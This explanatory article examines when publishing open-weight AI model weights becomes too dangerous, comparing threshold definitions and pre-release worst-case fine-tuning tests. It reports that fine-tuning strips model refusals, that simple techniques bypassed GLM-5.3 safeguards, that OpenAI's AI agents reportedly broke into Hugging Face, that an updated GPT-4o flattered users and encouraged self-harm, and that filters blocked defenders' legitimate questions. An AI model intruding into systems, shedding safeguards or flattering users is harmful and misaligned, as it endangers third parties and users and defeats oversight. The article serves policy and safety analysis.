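# When Releasing Open-Weight AI Models Becomes Too Dangerous: The Proposed Capability Thresholds and the Arguments for Each

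## What it means to release a model's weights

An open-weight AI model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai have published models this way. The best-known models behind ChatGPT and Claude are closed, which means customers can reach them only through the developer's service, where the developer can monitor use, filter it and cut it off. Nobody can take back a published model. Companies, researchers and governments disagree about how capable a model has to be before publishing it becomes too dangerous.

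### What the weights are

A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that predicts what comes next in a piece of text. A program first converts the text to numbers. Each unit of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by numbers of its own, adds up the products and passes on the result. With two inputs x₁ and x₂, a unit computes something like f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where f is a simple fixed function. The w's are the weights, but people also use "weights" loosely to mean "parameters", which are all the numbers that training adjusts, including b. These numbers start out random. During training, the network processes trillions of fragments of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to improve the predictions. The trained model's abilities, from translating Portuguese to finding a bug in a web server, depend on the final values of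 these numbers.

Training a large model is expensive, but copying its weights costs almost nothing. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, published in August 2026, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At the common size of two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 640 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Running such a model is harder than storing it. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models need specialised hardware, while others run on a personal device.

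Open-weight models differ from open-source software, although many people call them "open source". Open-source software comes as source code, which programmers can read and change line by line. Nobody can look through a model's 320 billion weights and pick out the ones that let it write malware. Most developers also keep back the training data, so an outsider can alter the model but cannot rebuild it. In October 2024, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI. Most open-weight releases fall short of this definition, which requires the training code and detailed information about the data as well as the weights.

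Open-weight models also differ from open-source software in whether users want fixes. A security hole in Linux mostly hurts the people who run Linux, so they want it fixed. But someone using a model to help attack other people has no reason to install a safer version.

### Which safeguards survive publication

With a closed model, every question and answer passes through computers that the developer controls, and most safeguards depend on that control. The table shows what a developer keeps and loses when it releases the weights. It draws on *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a set of tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

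| Safeguard | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Available | Available, and every copy has it, but users can train the material back in |
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | Available, and the developer can improve it after release | Available, but users can train it away |
| Filters on questions and answers | The developer applies them to every exchange | Users can switch them off |
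| Identity checks, monitoring and account bans | Available | Unavailable to the developer for downloaded copies |
| Repair or withdrawal | Possible at any time | Reaches only users who choose to update |

Closed models are not secure either. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. But the developer of a closed model can often see these attempts and respond.

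Filtering dangerous material out of the training data looks like the most promising option for open weights, because a model that never saw the material has less for a misuser to recover. Casper and colleagues report that protection has been more durable when developers filtered out whole areas of science than when they filtered out narrow topics or rudeness. The results also depend on how the filtering is done, and one attempt on gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, did not work. Filtering may not work at all for hacking, because attackers and defenders need largely the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem.

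### Why nobody can undo a release

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025 that show how publishing a model's weights limits a developer's ability to withdraw it. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Later that year, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If testers had found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could have asked Hugging Face to remove it, but existing copies would still have worked and their owners could have shared them.

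Anyone with a copy of a model can also modify it. Companies use further training, or fine-tuning, to adapt models to fields such as law or medicine, but it can also undo a model's refusals. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make removing them onerous. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk at the research organisation FAR.AI, Casper puts the number of shared models with deliberately removed safeguards at about 7,000. That figure doesn't measure misuse, and most users of these models may only want a chatbot that doesn't lecture them.

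A company that serves a closed model can notice that an account is probing a power utility and shut the account down. No one can do this for a model running on a private machine. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found misuse of open-weight models harder both to prevent and to trace, according to a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development. The difficulty of tracing weakens the evidence on both sides of the dispute. If investigators connect few attacks to open models, that may be because few occurred, or because nobody could tell which model the attackers had used.

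All this changes what a developer has to know before release. With a closed model the company can start cautiously, see what people do with it, and tighten the rules. With open weights the judgement has to be right on the day, and it has to cover whatever tools and training methods people will later attach to the model. (It does not follow that an old model stays equally dangerous for ever. Once defenders have repaired the flaws it can find, it is a less useful weapon, though many organisations are slow to repair anything.)

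### What openness is good for

People who want limits on open models mostly do not deny their value. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He adds that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on them.

The most practical benefit is control. A hospital or a bank can run an open model on its own machines without sending data to anyone, and it can adapt the model to its own work. AISI also notes that no provider can change or retire the model it relies on. For these users, the permanence that makes a dangerous release irreversible is a reason to choose open weights.

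Open-weight models are also cheap. AISI's tests included long simulated cyberattacks in which a model could process up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments companies use to set prices. At advertised prices, a full run cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The three models did not perform equally well, but the price differences are large enough to explain much of the demand for open-weight models. Low prices help attackers as much as they help small businesses.

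Releasing a model's weights lets researchers read and alter the numbers inside it while it runs. They need this access to study how the model arrives at an answer, and no ordinary service offers it. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 with opening a near-frontier model to independent safety research. It is less clear how much of this research needs the largest models, since much published work on model internals uses small ones.

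Open weights also let many firms build competing products on models they could not afford to train from scratch. This argument is central to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter whose signatories nonetheless concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

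The same summary includes an example of the risk of depending on closed models. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack using closed models, security filters meant to stop attackers blocked their questions, so they used an open model instead.

### Earlier disputes over release

OpenAI set off the first large dispute over releasing model weights in February 2019, when it announced that it would hold back the full version of GPT-2, its text generator with 1.5 billion parameters. It feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published a small version at once and larger ones in May and August, while looking for signs of abuse. By August, two recent graduates had published a replica. OpenAI released the full model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

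In February 2023, Meta tried another kind of restraint by offering the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, only to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone had posted a link to the files on a public forum. In June, two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to the company about spam, fraud, malware and harassment. Meta released Llama 2 more openly in July, allowing almost anyone to use it, including businesses.

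Biological weapons then became a prominent fear. Researchers at MIT argued that language models could give dangerous information to people who lacked it. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) criticised their study for not comparing the models with what anyone could find online. The research organisation RAND and OpenAI each made that comparison, and neither found that participants with a language model did significantly better than those with only the internet. Princeton Engineering (2024) reported that a review by Princeton and Stanford researchers and their collaborators found "very little evidence" that open language models could help bad actors more than closed ones or ordinary tools.

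Some people were already arguing about models that did not yet exist. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, collected statements from both sides. The Centre for the Governance of AI said the risks of open release might outweigh the benefits for some highly capable models "likely to be developed in the near future". Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, warned that requiring licences for large models would impede open-source development and slow innovation dramatically.

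Chinese developers brought those future models closer. When R1 appeared in January 2025, much of the alarm in Washington and on Wall Street was about Chinese competition, and less of it was about misuse. In 2026 the worry was hacking. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at that date. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two outside evaluations found it on a par with leading American models at investigating intrusions and discovering vulnerabilities. In July another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced Kimi K3, after which US officials were reportedly considering a ban on the use of Chinese open-weight models by American companies. AISI estimated that open models were four to seven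 months behind closed ones at hacking. Z.ai was itself cautious with GLM-5.3 in August, giving it to vetted security partners first and publishing the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation. OpenAI had taken nine months to release GPT-2, which had about one two-hundredth as many parameters.

The fears about text generators in 2019 and 2023 exceeded what the models could do. Image generators are an exception. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight ones have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The false alarms about text generators are a weak reason for some scepticism about the new alarm. Nobody had measured GPT-2 doing anything dangerous, whereas in AISI's tests GLM-5.2 completed about 11 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network without active defenders.

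### Where people now draw the line

Some hold that open models have already crossed the threshold, at least in hacking. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic, which sells closed models, report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They conclude that the model's lax safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, though they grant that defenders benefit too.

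Others think that open models are far from enabling a catastrophe and that restricting them would mainly hurt defenders. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, accepts that AI is dangerous in some respects but puts its threat to humanity at "near zero" (Jornal 24 Horas, 2026, *O risco da IA para a humanidade é 'próximo de zero'*). He told the UN Security Council in September that open-source AI had helped his team fight off the July attack (Stanciuc, 2026, *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders*).

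A third group would draw the line at autonomy, when a system can plan and carry out complex tasks without human help, and above all when it could sustain or improve itself. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, the pseudonymous danielms (2026), who discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models, argues that current open models are neither intelligent enough nor able to run for long enough to begin improving themselves. This argument comes close to the third group's view. It doesn't include a release threshold, but it implies that open models would become a more immediate problem once they could begin improving themselves.

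## Three ways to define too dangerous

People who agree about what a model can do may still disagree about publishing it, because they mean different things by "too dangerous". Some mean that the model has an ability no downloadable model should have. Others mean that publishing it would make the world noticeably more dangerous. Still others mean that publishing it would do more harm than good.

### The definitions

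An absolute threshold depends only on what the model can do, whatever else is already available. Write C(M) for model M's ability at some dangerous task, such as the share of untrained people who can complete the task with its help, and C* for the line. The developer withholds the weights if

C(M) ≥ C*

With open weights, C(M) has to mean the most capability that a skilled misuser could get from the model by training it further. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, argues that C* should also be lower for open weights than for closed models, because the developer can't filter or monitor use after release. Other absolute lines are defined by expected harm. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing it into categories, with the precautions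 for each fixed in advance.

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds. Let R(W) be the yearly risk of some catastrophe in the world as it stands, with its search engines, textbooks and existing models, and let R(W + M) be the risk once M is public. The developer withholds the weights if the difference exceeds some allowance δ:

R(W + M) − R(W) > δ

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines marginal risk in much the same way. Researchers usually assess it through uplift, which is how much having the model increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. In an uplift study, they compare people who have the model with people who have, for example, only the internet.

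Under a net-benefit threshold, the developer withholds the weights if the expected harm of publishing exceeds the expected benefit:

p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … > E[B]

Each h is a possible harm, each p is the probability that publishing causes it, and E[B] is the expected benefit. Both sides include only the difference that publishing makes.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. In the invented example below, 50 untrained people a year attempt some attack, and each success causes $20 million in damage. Model A arrives when a nearly equal model is already public, while Model B arrives when no comparable model is public.

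| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with the model | 12% | 8% |
| Chance with what is already available | 11% | 2% |
| Added harm per year | $10 million | $60 million |
| Added benefit per year | $4 million | $500 million |
| Absolute test (withhold at 10% or more) | Withhold | Publish |
| Marginal test (withhold if the chance rises by more than 2 points) | Publish | Withhold |
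| Net-benefit test | Withhold | Publish |

Model A is over the absolute line but adds little risk. It still fails the net-benefit test because it is a near-copy of an existing model and so adds little benefit too. Model B quadruples the attackers' chance of success, but its benefits are still more than eight times the damage. Someone could reasonably want to stop either model, but would need a different definition for each.

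### Working out the marginal risk

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that AI companies increasingly judge their models by marginal risk. This is considered easier to measure than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare, so nobody has good data on absolute risk, but an experimenter can at least compare people who have a model with people who don't.

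The standard account of how to do this for open weights comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. (Some of the 25 authors worked at organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.) They adapt a method from computer security, in which an analyst works through six steps:

1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse, how someone would carry it out and who that someone is, since a lone hacker and a state agency have very different resources.
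2. Describe the existing risk without open models. Criminals were sending fraudulent emails long before they had language models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters, and laws against distributing abusive images.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. An open model that repeats what Wikipedia has on a virus adds little, while one that helps attackers get past a working defence may add a lot.
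5. Judge how easily defenders could adapt, including by using open models themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for example about how fast models will improve or how cheap they will be to run.

Kapoor and colleagues then picked one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and scored it against these steps. All were incomplete except a study of child sexual abuse material. A study of pandemic pathogens didn't compare language models with the internet or examine how a rogue individual might attempt the same thing without a model. A discussion of malware offered no evidence that open models had contributed to any attack. An analysis of disinformation covered the cost of writing propaganda but not of running the accounts that spread it, which Kapoor and colleagues think is probably much larger.

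They add that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but it doesn't show on its own that open models increase the risk. It doesn't rule out an increase either, which people who cite the paper against regulation could mention more often.

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two kinds of misuse. They found considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but fine-tuned open models let people with no skill produce them, in some cases on a phone. They judged the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had free tools for it, defenders could use the same models, and nobody had shown that malicious users were succeeding with open ones. They stated that this judgement assumed the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as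 models improved. People who now think open models are too dangerous because of their hacking abilities are in effect rejecting that assumption.

The method has limits, most of which Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. It has no way to weigh benefits against risks, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. They also set aside AI takeover scenarios as speculative. Marginal analysis doesn't suit those scenarios well anyway. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to estimate each number in a scenario first without language models, largely from historical frequencies, and then with them, but notes that loss of control has no such baseline. Nobody could lose control of a capable AI system before one existed, so for the first system that could escape control, the marginal risk of losing control is the same as the total risk.

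Step four is also harder than it looks, because a small gain in ability can be a large gain in risk. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains this with ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is whatever the actor can use to reach it: money, expertise, equipment, and now AI. A model that explains uranium enrichment adds a rung to everyone's ladder, but a novice with no centrifuges remains far below the gate, while a state with engineers and a civilian nuclear industry may be much closer. An analyst who averages over all users will therefore miss that a big improvement may add almost no risk, while a slight one may add a great deal if it is the last rung somebody needed.

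### The moving baseline

The most serious problem with the marginal definition is that once a model is public, it becomes part of W, the world against which the next developer measures its own model.

Suppose the yearly risk of some catastrophe is 0.1%, and a rule allows each release to raise that risk by up to 10% of its current level. If every release raises it by the full 10% and nothing else changes, the yearly risk after n releases is 0.1% × 1.1ⁿ.

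| Releases | Yearly risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.11% |
| 5 | 0.16% |
| 10 | 0.26% |
| 25 | 1.08% |

After ten releases the risk has risen from 0.10% to 0.26%, more than two and a half times its starting level, though no release has broken the rule. A single model that caused the same increase would have broken it by a wide margin. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "boiling frog" problem, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, calls it "risk creep". In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel make a similar complaint about OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss after comparing it with existing models. They describe this approach as "based on a moving target".

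David Krueger, an AI researcher, goes further in *Marginal risk is BS*, pointing out that a developer whose next model would fail the test can move at the same pace in smaller steps, each of which passes. In the example above, the test forbids a 21% increase but allows two successive 10% increases, which compound to the same total. Several developers can also use their allowances at once. If ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total goes up by about 10%.

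Krueger also suggested that, with three to ten leading developers, each must account for between a tenth and a third of the total risk. A commenter showed that the share can be much smaller. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building a system that could kill everyone, and the first such system has only a 10% chance of being safe. The chance of disaster is 89.28%. With only two developers it would still be 86.4%, so the third adds less than three percentage points. Krueger accepted the correction, but it does little to defend the marginal test, because each of the three developers could truthfully say that it adds less than three points to a risk of nearly 90%.

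An obvious fix is to freeze the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) contrasts a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a "post-AI" one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about specifying which they use. If the baseline were frozen at 0.1% with the same 10% allowance, the risk from all releases together could never exceed 0.11%. But a cap on total risk is effectively an absolute threshold, with the same drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum objects that a fixed standard could handicap careful developers while others carry on, and that threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI.

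Defenders of the marginal test can reasonably reply that banning the tenth model leaves the first nine available. In the example, the yearly risk after nine releases is already about 0.236%. Withholding the tenth model would avoid another 0.024 percentage points, but its developer cannot return the risk to the original 0.1%. Kapoor and colleagues similarly argue that people will keep misusing already released models to make fake sexual images, however safe future models are.

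The reply is right about the tenth decision taken alone, but it is less convincing as a defence of the rule, because people adopt a rule before they know how many releases it will cover and could choose to limit the total increase instead. Tse and colleagues also compare each model with existing ones, but they want developers to review periodically whether the accumulated increases mean the threshold should change.

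The reply also depends on the tenth model adding little when the ninth is just as capable. According to Williams and colleagues, that would require misusers to know about the existing model, to be able to switch to it easily, and to gain nothing from using both. They think the first two conditions are questionable and the last is unlikely, since models with different strengths can be more useful together. They are discussing companies that relax their safeguards to match a rival's, but the same conditions apply when a developer publishes weights.

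### When the ability is already public

An absolute threshold stays fixed, but it can block a release without improving safety. Kapoor and colleagues gave ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 2 the same faulty code, and both found the flaw. If a government now set its threshold at that ability, it would block the release of even modest new models, while attackers could still use Llama 2.

Supporters of absolute lines can answer that the time to enforce a line is before the first model crosses it. That is true, but it doesn't help much once a model has crossed. Keeping the line in place then means giving up the benefits of every later model above it to prevent misuse that is already possible, while raising the line each time a model crosses it amounts to using a marginal test.

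The meaning of "already public" matters when people can reach an ability only through a closed model. Publishing an equally capable open model doesn't extend what AI can do, but it removes the developer's control over how that ability is used. How much this adds to the risk depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against simply assuming that they do.

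An absolute threshold can also become too strict or too lenient as the world changes. Tse and colleagues argue that the same ability can be above or below the threshold depending on how well a society can withstand misuse. If suppliers of synthetic DNA start checking every order, for instance, a model that helps people design pathogens becomes somewhat less dangerous, even though its weights haven't changed. This is a reason to revise an absolute threshold in response to evidence about defences, which is different from revising it because a competitor has released a model.

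### Small chances of very large harm

In theory, weighing harm against benefit avoids both problems. A near-copy of a public model can be released if it adds more good than harm. Small steps are also less worrying, because if each release really does more good than harm in the world it enters, so does the whole series.

The difficulty is estimating the probability of harm precisely enough. Suppose that publishing a model would bring $2 billion a year in benefits, but would also carry some yearly chance of causing a pandemic that would cost $30 trillion. The expected harm equals the benefits when that chance is 1 in 15,000. Someone who estimates it at 1 in 10,000 expects $3 billion of harm a year and should withhold the model, while someone who estimates it at 1 in 20,000 expects $1.5 billion and should publish. Nobody has the data to determine which estimate is more accurate. Experience after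 the release wouldn't settle the question either, because even at 1 in 10,000 there is a 99.9% chance that ten years would pass without such a pandemic.

This is roughly the case with biological weapons. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* (2025) that if open models can help amateurs make such weapons, most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of something terrible. (He still thinks releasing those models would probably do more good than harm, for reasons related to later and larger risks from AI.) An estimate that left out every improbable disaster would omit most of what people are worried about, though it would be easier to make. The Frontier Model Forum says companies can include unlikely catastrophes if there is a credible path to them, but should try not to become too speculative. That leaves a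 lot to the judgement of whoever decides what is credible. That judgement is hardest for the most capable models because, as AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* notes, the risks of older models are better understood.

The answer also depends on the alternative to publishing. Tse and colleagues observe that the choice is often between kinds of release, such as open weights, a monitored service or access for vetted researchers. Suppose a closed service would deliver 90% of the $2 billion benefit and its safeguards would prevent the pandemic. Open weights would then add only $200 million, and the chance of a pandemic at which expected harm equals the added benefit would fall to 1 in 150,000. Because a release is permanent, waiting has some value if a few more months of testing would narrow the estimates.

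Even accurate totals of benefits and harms would not show who gains and who loses. A company and its customers receive much of the benefit of a release, but a pandemic the model helped cause would kill people who had never heard of it. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that companies can't decide alone what trade-off is acceptable and that the decision needs public debate.

### Who is deciding

A company, a legislature and a campaigner control different things, so they can reasonably use different thresholds for the same model.

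A developer controls its own releases but largely has to accept other people's, so marginal risk is a natural test for it. Anthropic's May 2025 policy uses this test, though for safeguards and not the publication of weights. If another company passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because doing so would add little risk. It would also press the US government to bring the overall risk down to an acceptable level. The company would therefore judge itself by marginal risk and ask the state to apply something closer to an absolute limit. Williams and colleagues worry that this kind of clause will let the least responsible company set the standard for all of them. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator that it may cut its safety measures because a competitor has had more deaths.

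A law covers many releases at once, so legislators can limit the total risk in a way that no single developer can. They can also deal with cases where one company holds a model back as too dangerous and another freely publishes something similar, which the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes in *Beyond the binary*. But a national law doesn't stop a developer abroad from publishing, and it has other drawbacks. Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers of open models could find it impossible to comply with rules that made them responsible for how other people use the weights. So a release can be a mistake without justifying a law against releases of that kind. A law may also be justified even when each release is defensible on its own, if together they create a risk that voters would not accept.

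Campaigning against a release requires a further calculation. Let q be the amount by which a campaign would reduce the chance of publication, and K what the campaign would cost, including the goodwill and attention it uses up. Campaigning is worthwhile if

q × (expected harm − expected benefit) > K

Greenblatt makes this distinction in words. He counts op-eds, lobbying and organising AI companies' employees as campaigning, but not simply saying that a release would be bad. He argues that open models are popular and that opposing them loses political support. Even for more capable models, whose release he thinks would probably be harmful, he is unsure that a campaign makes sense, because companies and governments may well hold such models back anyway, which would make q small. He would rather press companies to keep their safety commitments and to be honest about what their models can do.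 One commenter replied that some people should still object loudly in advance, so that they have credibility if things go wrong. The formula leaves out this benefit, which could be large if an early disaster changed what governments were willing to do.

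## How an open-weight model is tested before release

Developers usually check an open-weight model's safety by sending it harmful requests and reporting how often it refuses. This tests the version they release, but someone who wants to misuse the model can run a modified one. On a set of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, OpenAI's gpt-oss scored about 0% as released because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's researchers trained it to stop refusing and to do better at biology, it outscored human experts, who scored roughly 20%.

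In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested an open-weight model before release using worst-case fine-tuning, in which a developer deliberately trains its own model to have harmful capabilities to learn what someone misusing it could achieve. The developer then compares the fine-tuned version with its threshold. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

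### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. The researchers first made a version that refused almost no requests and was otherwise as capable as before. Then they tried to make it as dangerous as they could in two fields. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find hidden text.

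OpenAI did not try to improve gpt-oss's ability to do AI research. OpenAI tracks this ability as a danger too, but it thought the model was far from being dangerous in this way and that a little more training wouldn't change that.

They compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" level of risk. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the worst-case version of gpt-oss was weaker than o3, it was presumably below High as well, so this was in effect a test of absolute risk. To test marginal risk, they also compared the results with those of open models that people could already download, namely DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

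In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge but did worse on the company's other tests. It was still much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, although the researchers had given it extra training to address that weakness. It was generally the strongest of the open models, but mostly by small margins. It matched Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly beat R1 on laboratory procedures, and had a clear lead only on a new troubleshooting test. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on these, and three to five points better than R1 with a web browser.

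In cybersecurity, the extra training raised the model's score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error, and the score stayed below o3's. On simulated networks, where a model has to link several steps of an attack, every model tested, including o3, scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues mostly blame general failings: gpt-oss managed its time badly, used tools poorly and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Training also couldn't help by removing refusals, because the model had never refused these tasks.

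An attacker can try again after failing. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone looking for flaws in open-source code on a private machine, but an intruder who has to stay unnoticed on a live network can't fail hundreds of times.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after this training. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues accept that releasing gpt-oss may have added a little to the biological abilities of open models. They write that their findings contributed to the decision to release it.

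### Objections to the test

Wallace and colleagues concede that the baseline for comparison with other open models shifts as new models are released, and they want developers to consider absolute risk as well. The comparison was also uneven because only gpt-oss received the worst-case training. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, which is a safer error than the reverse. But the comparison didn't measure how dangerous the rivals could become with the same training, which anyone trying to set an absolute limit would want to know.

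Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI judged its own release by its own framework, with no outside oversight. OpenAI did get outside advice from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had limited the review to changes relevant to catastrophic risk that it could make within 14 business days using data it could obtain. The model card lists recommendations that OpenAI implemented and others that it did not adopt. But OpenAI, which wanted to publish the model, still defined High and decided whether gpt-oss had reached it.

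This was still more than its competitors did. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable evaluations. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights, Amodei proposes mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He thinks testing should settle whether open models add risk, and that it would have to be global, including China, to work. Such a rule would deal with developers who skip the tests, and could also deal with self-assessment if someone other than the developer made the final judgement.

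### What a test can miss

Testers may fail to make a model dangerous because it lacks the ability or because they didn't find the right way to bring that ability out. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI had fairly small sets of training data and gave the model only simple tools. Other researchers had already got better results from systems that divide a job among several copies of a model. But the OpenAI team also tried several further ways to improve the model's hacking, and none added more than four percentage points.

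The problem gets worse with time. The weights of gpt-oss will stay as they were in August 2025, but people will keep writing better software to run it with. Poor time management and clumsy tool use seem partly correctable with better software, so the cybersecurity result may become outdated sooner than the biology result. Casper and colleagues note that some modifications that require few resources have raised models well above their advertised abilities, and that nobody understands how much unused ability open models have.

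The tests also don't show whether anyone would succeed in the real world. Most of the biology questions are harmless stand-ins for steps where people tend to get stuck, and a model may correctly explain why an experiment failed even if its user couldn't carry out the experiment. High scores can therefore overstate the danger. Low scores are more informative, and Wallace and colleagues treat failure on the simulated networks as strong evidence that a model lacks skills it would need to carry out attacks by itself. But the strength of that evidence depends on whether the testers drew out most of what the model could do.

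There is also no agreed procedure for testing. Casper and colleagues report that most research on tampering covers only fine-tuning, although people can change a model in other ways, such as merging it with another. They also report that results can depend on small choices in the training. A safeguard may survive one attack and fail against a slightly different one. A small company may be unable to afford to imitate an attacker with a million dollars to spend, and if it tests against a poorer one, it will underestimate what the richer attacker could make its model do.

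A reassuring result for one model is weak evidence about the next. No model OpenAI tested in 2025 could get through the company's simulated networks without hints. Within a year, GLM-5.2 was completing about a third of AISI's simulated attack, though on a different network. Wallace and colleagues had already warned that if progress continued, even small open models might reach High, and developers would probably need new ways to keep people from retraining them for harm.

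### Protections meant to survive release

Most attempts at this add a protection after the main training, for example by teaching the model to refuse or making it "unlearn" a subject. Inventors of these protections often report that the protections withstand training on thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attack them, many fail within dozens of training steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) and the best last for several hundred.

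Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, attribute this to timing, because the defender has to finish before release while the attacker can keep training for as long as it takes. They tried six defences on four open-weight models, and in all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end of the attack than at release. But one defence kept harmfulness low on one model, and some attacks also damaged the attacked model's general ability, which would make it less useful to a criminal.

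Filtering the training data is more durable. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without texts related to biological threats. The filter flagged documents containing suspicious keywords, and in one version a small language model then checked some of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents from the main stage of training. The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of a test of threat-related biology, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

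O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models whose protections were added later. But the researchers call 300 million tokens "not a very large amount", since anyone equipped to run a hundred steps of training can easily run thousands.

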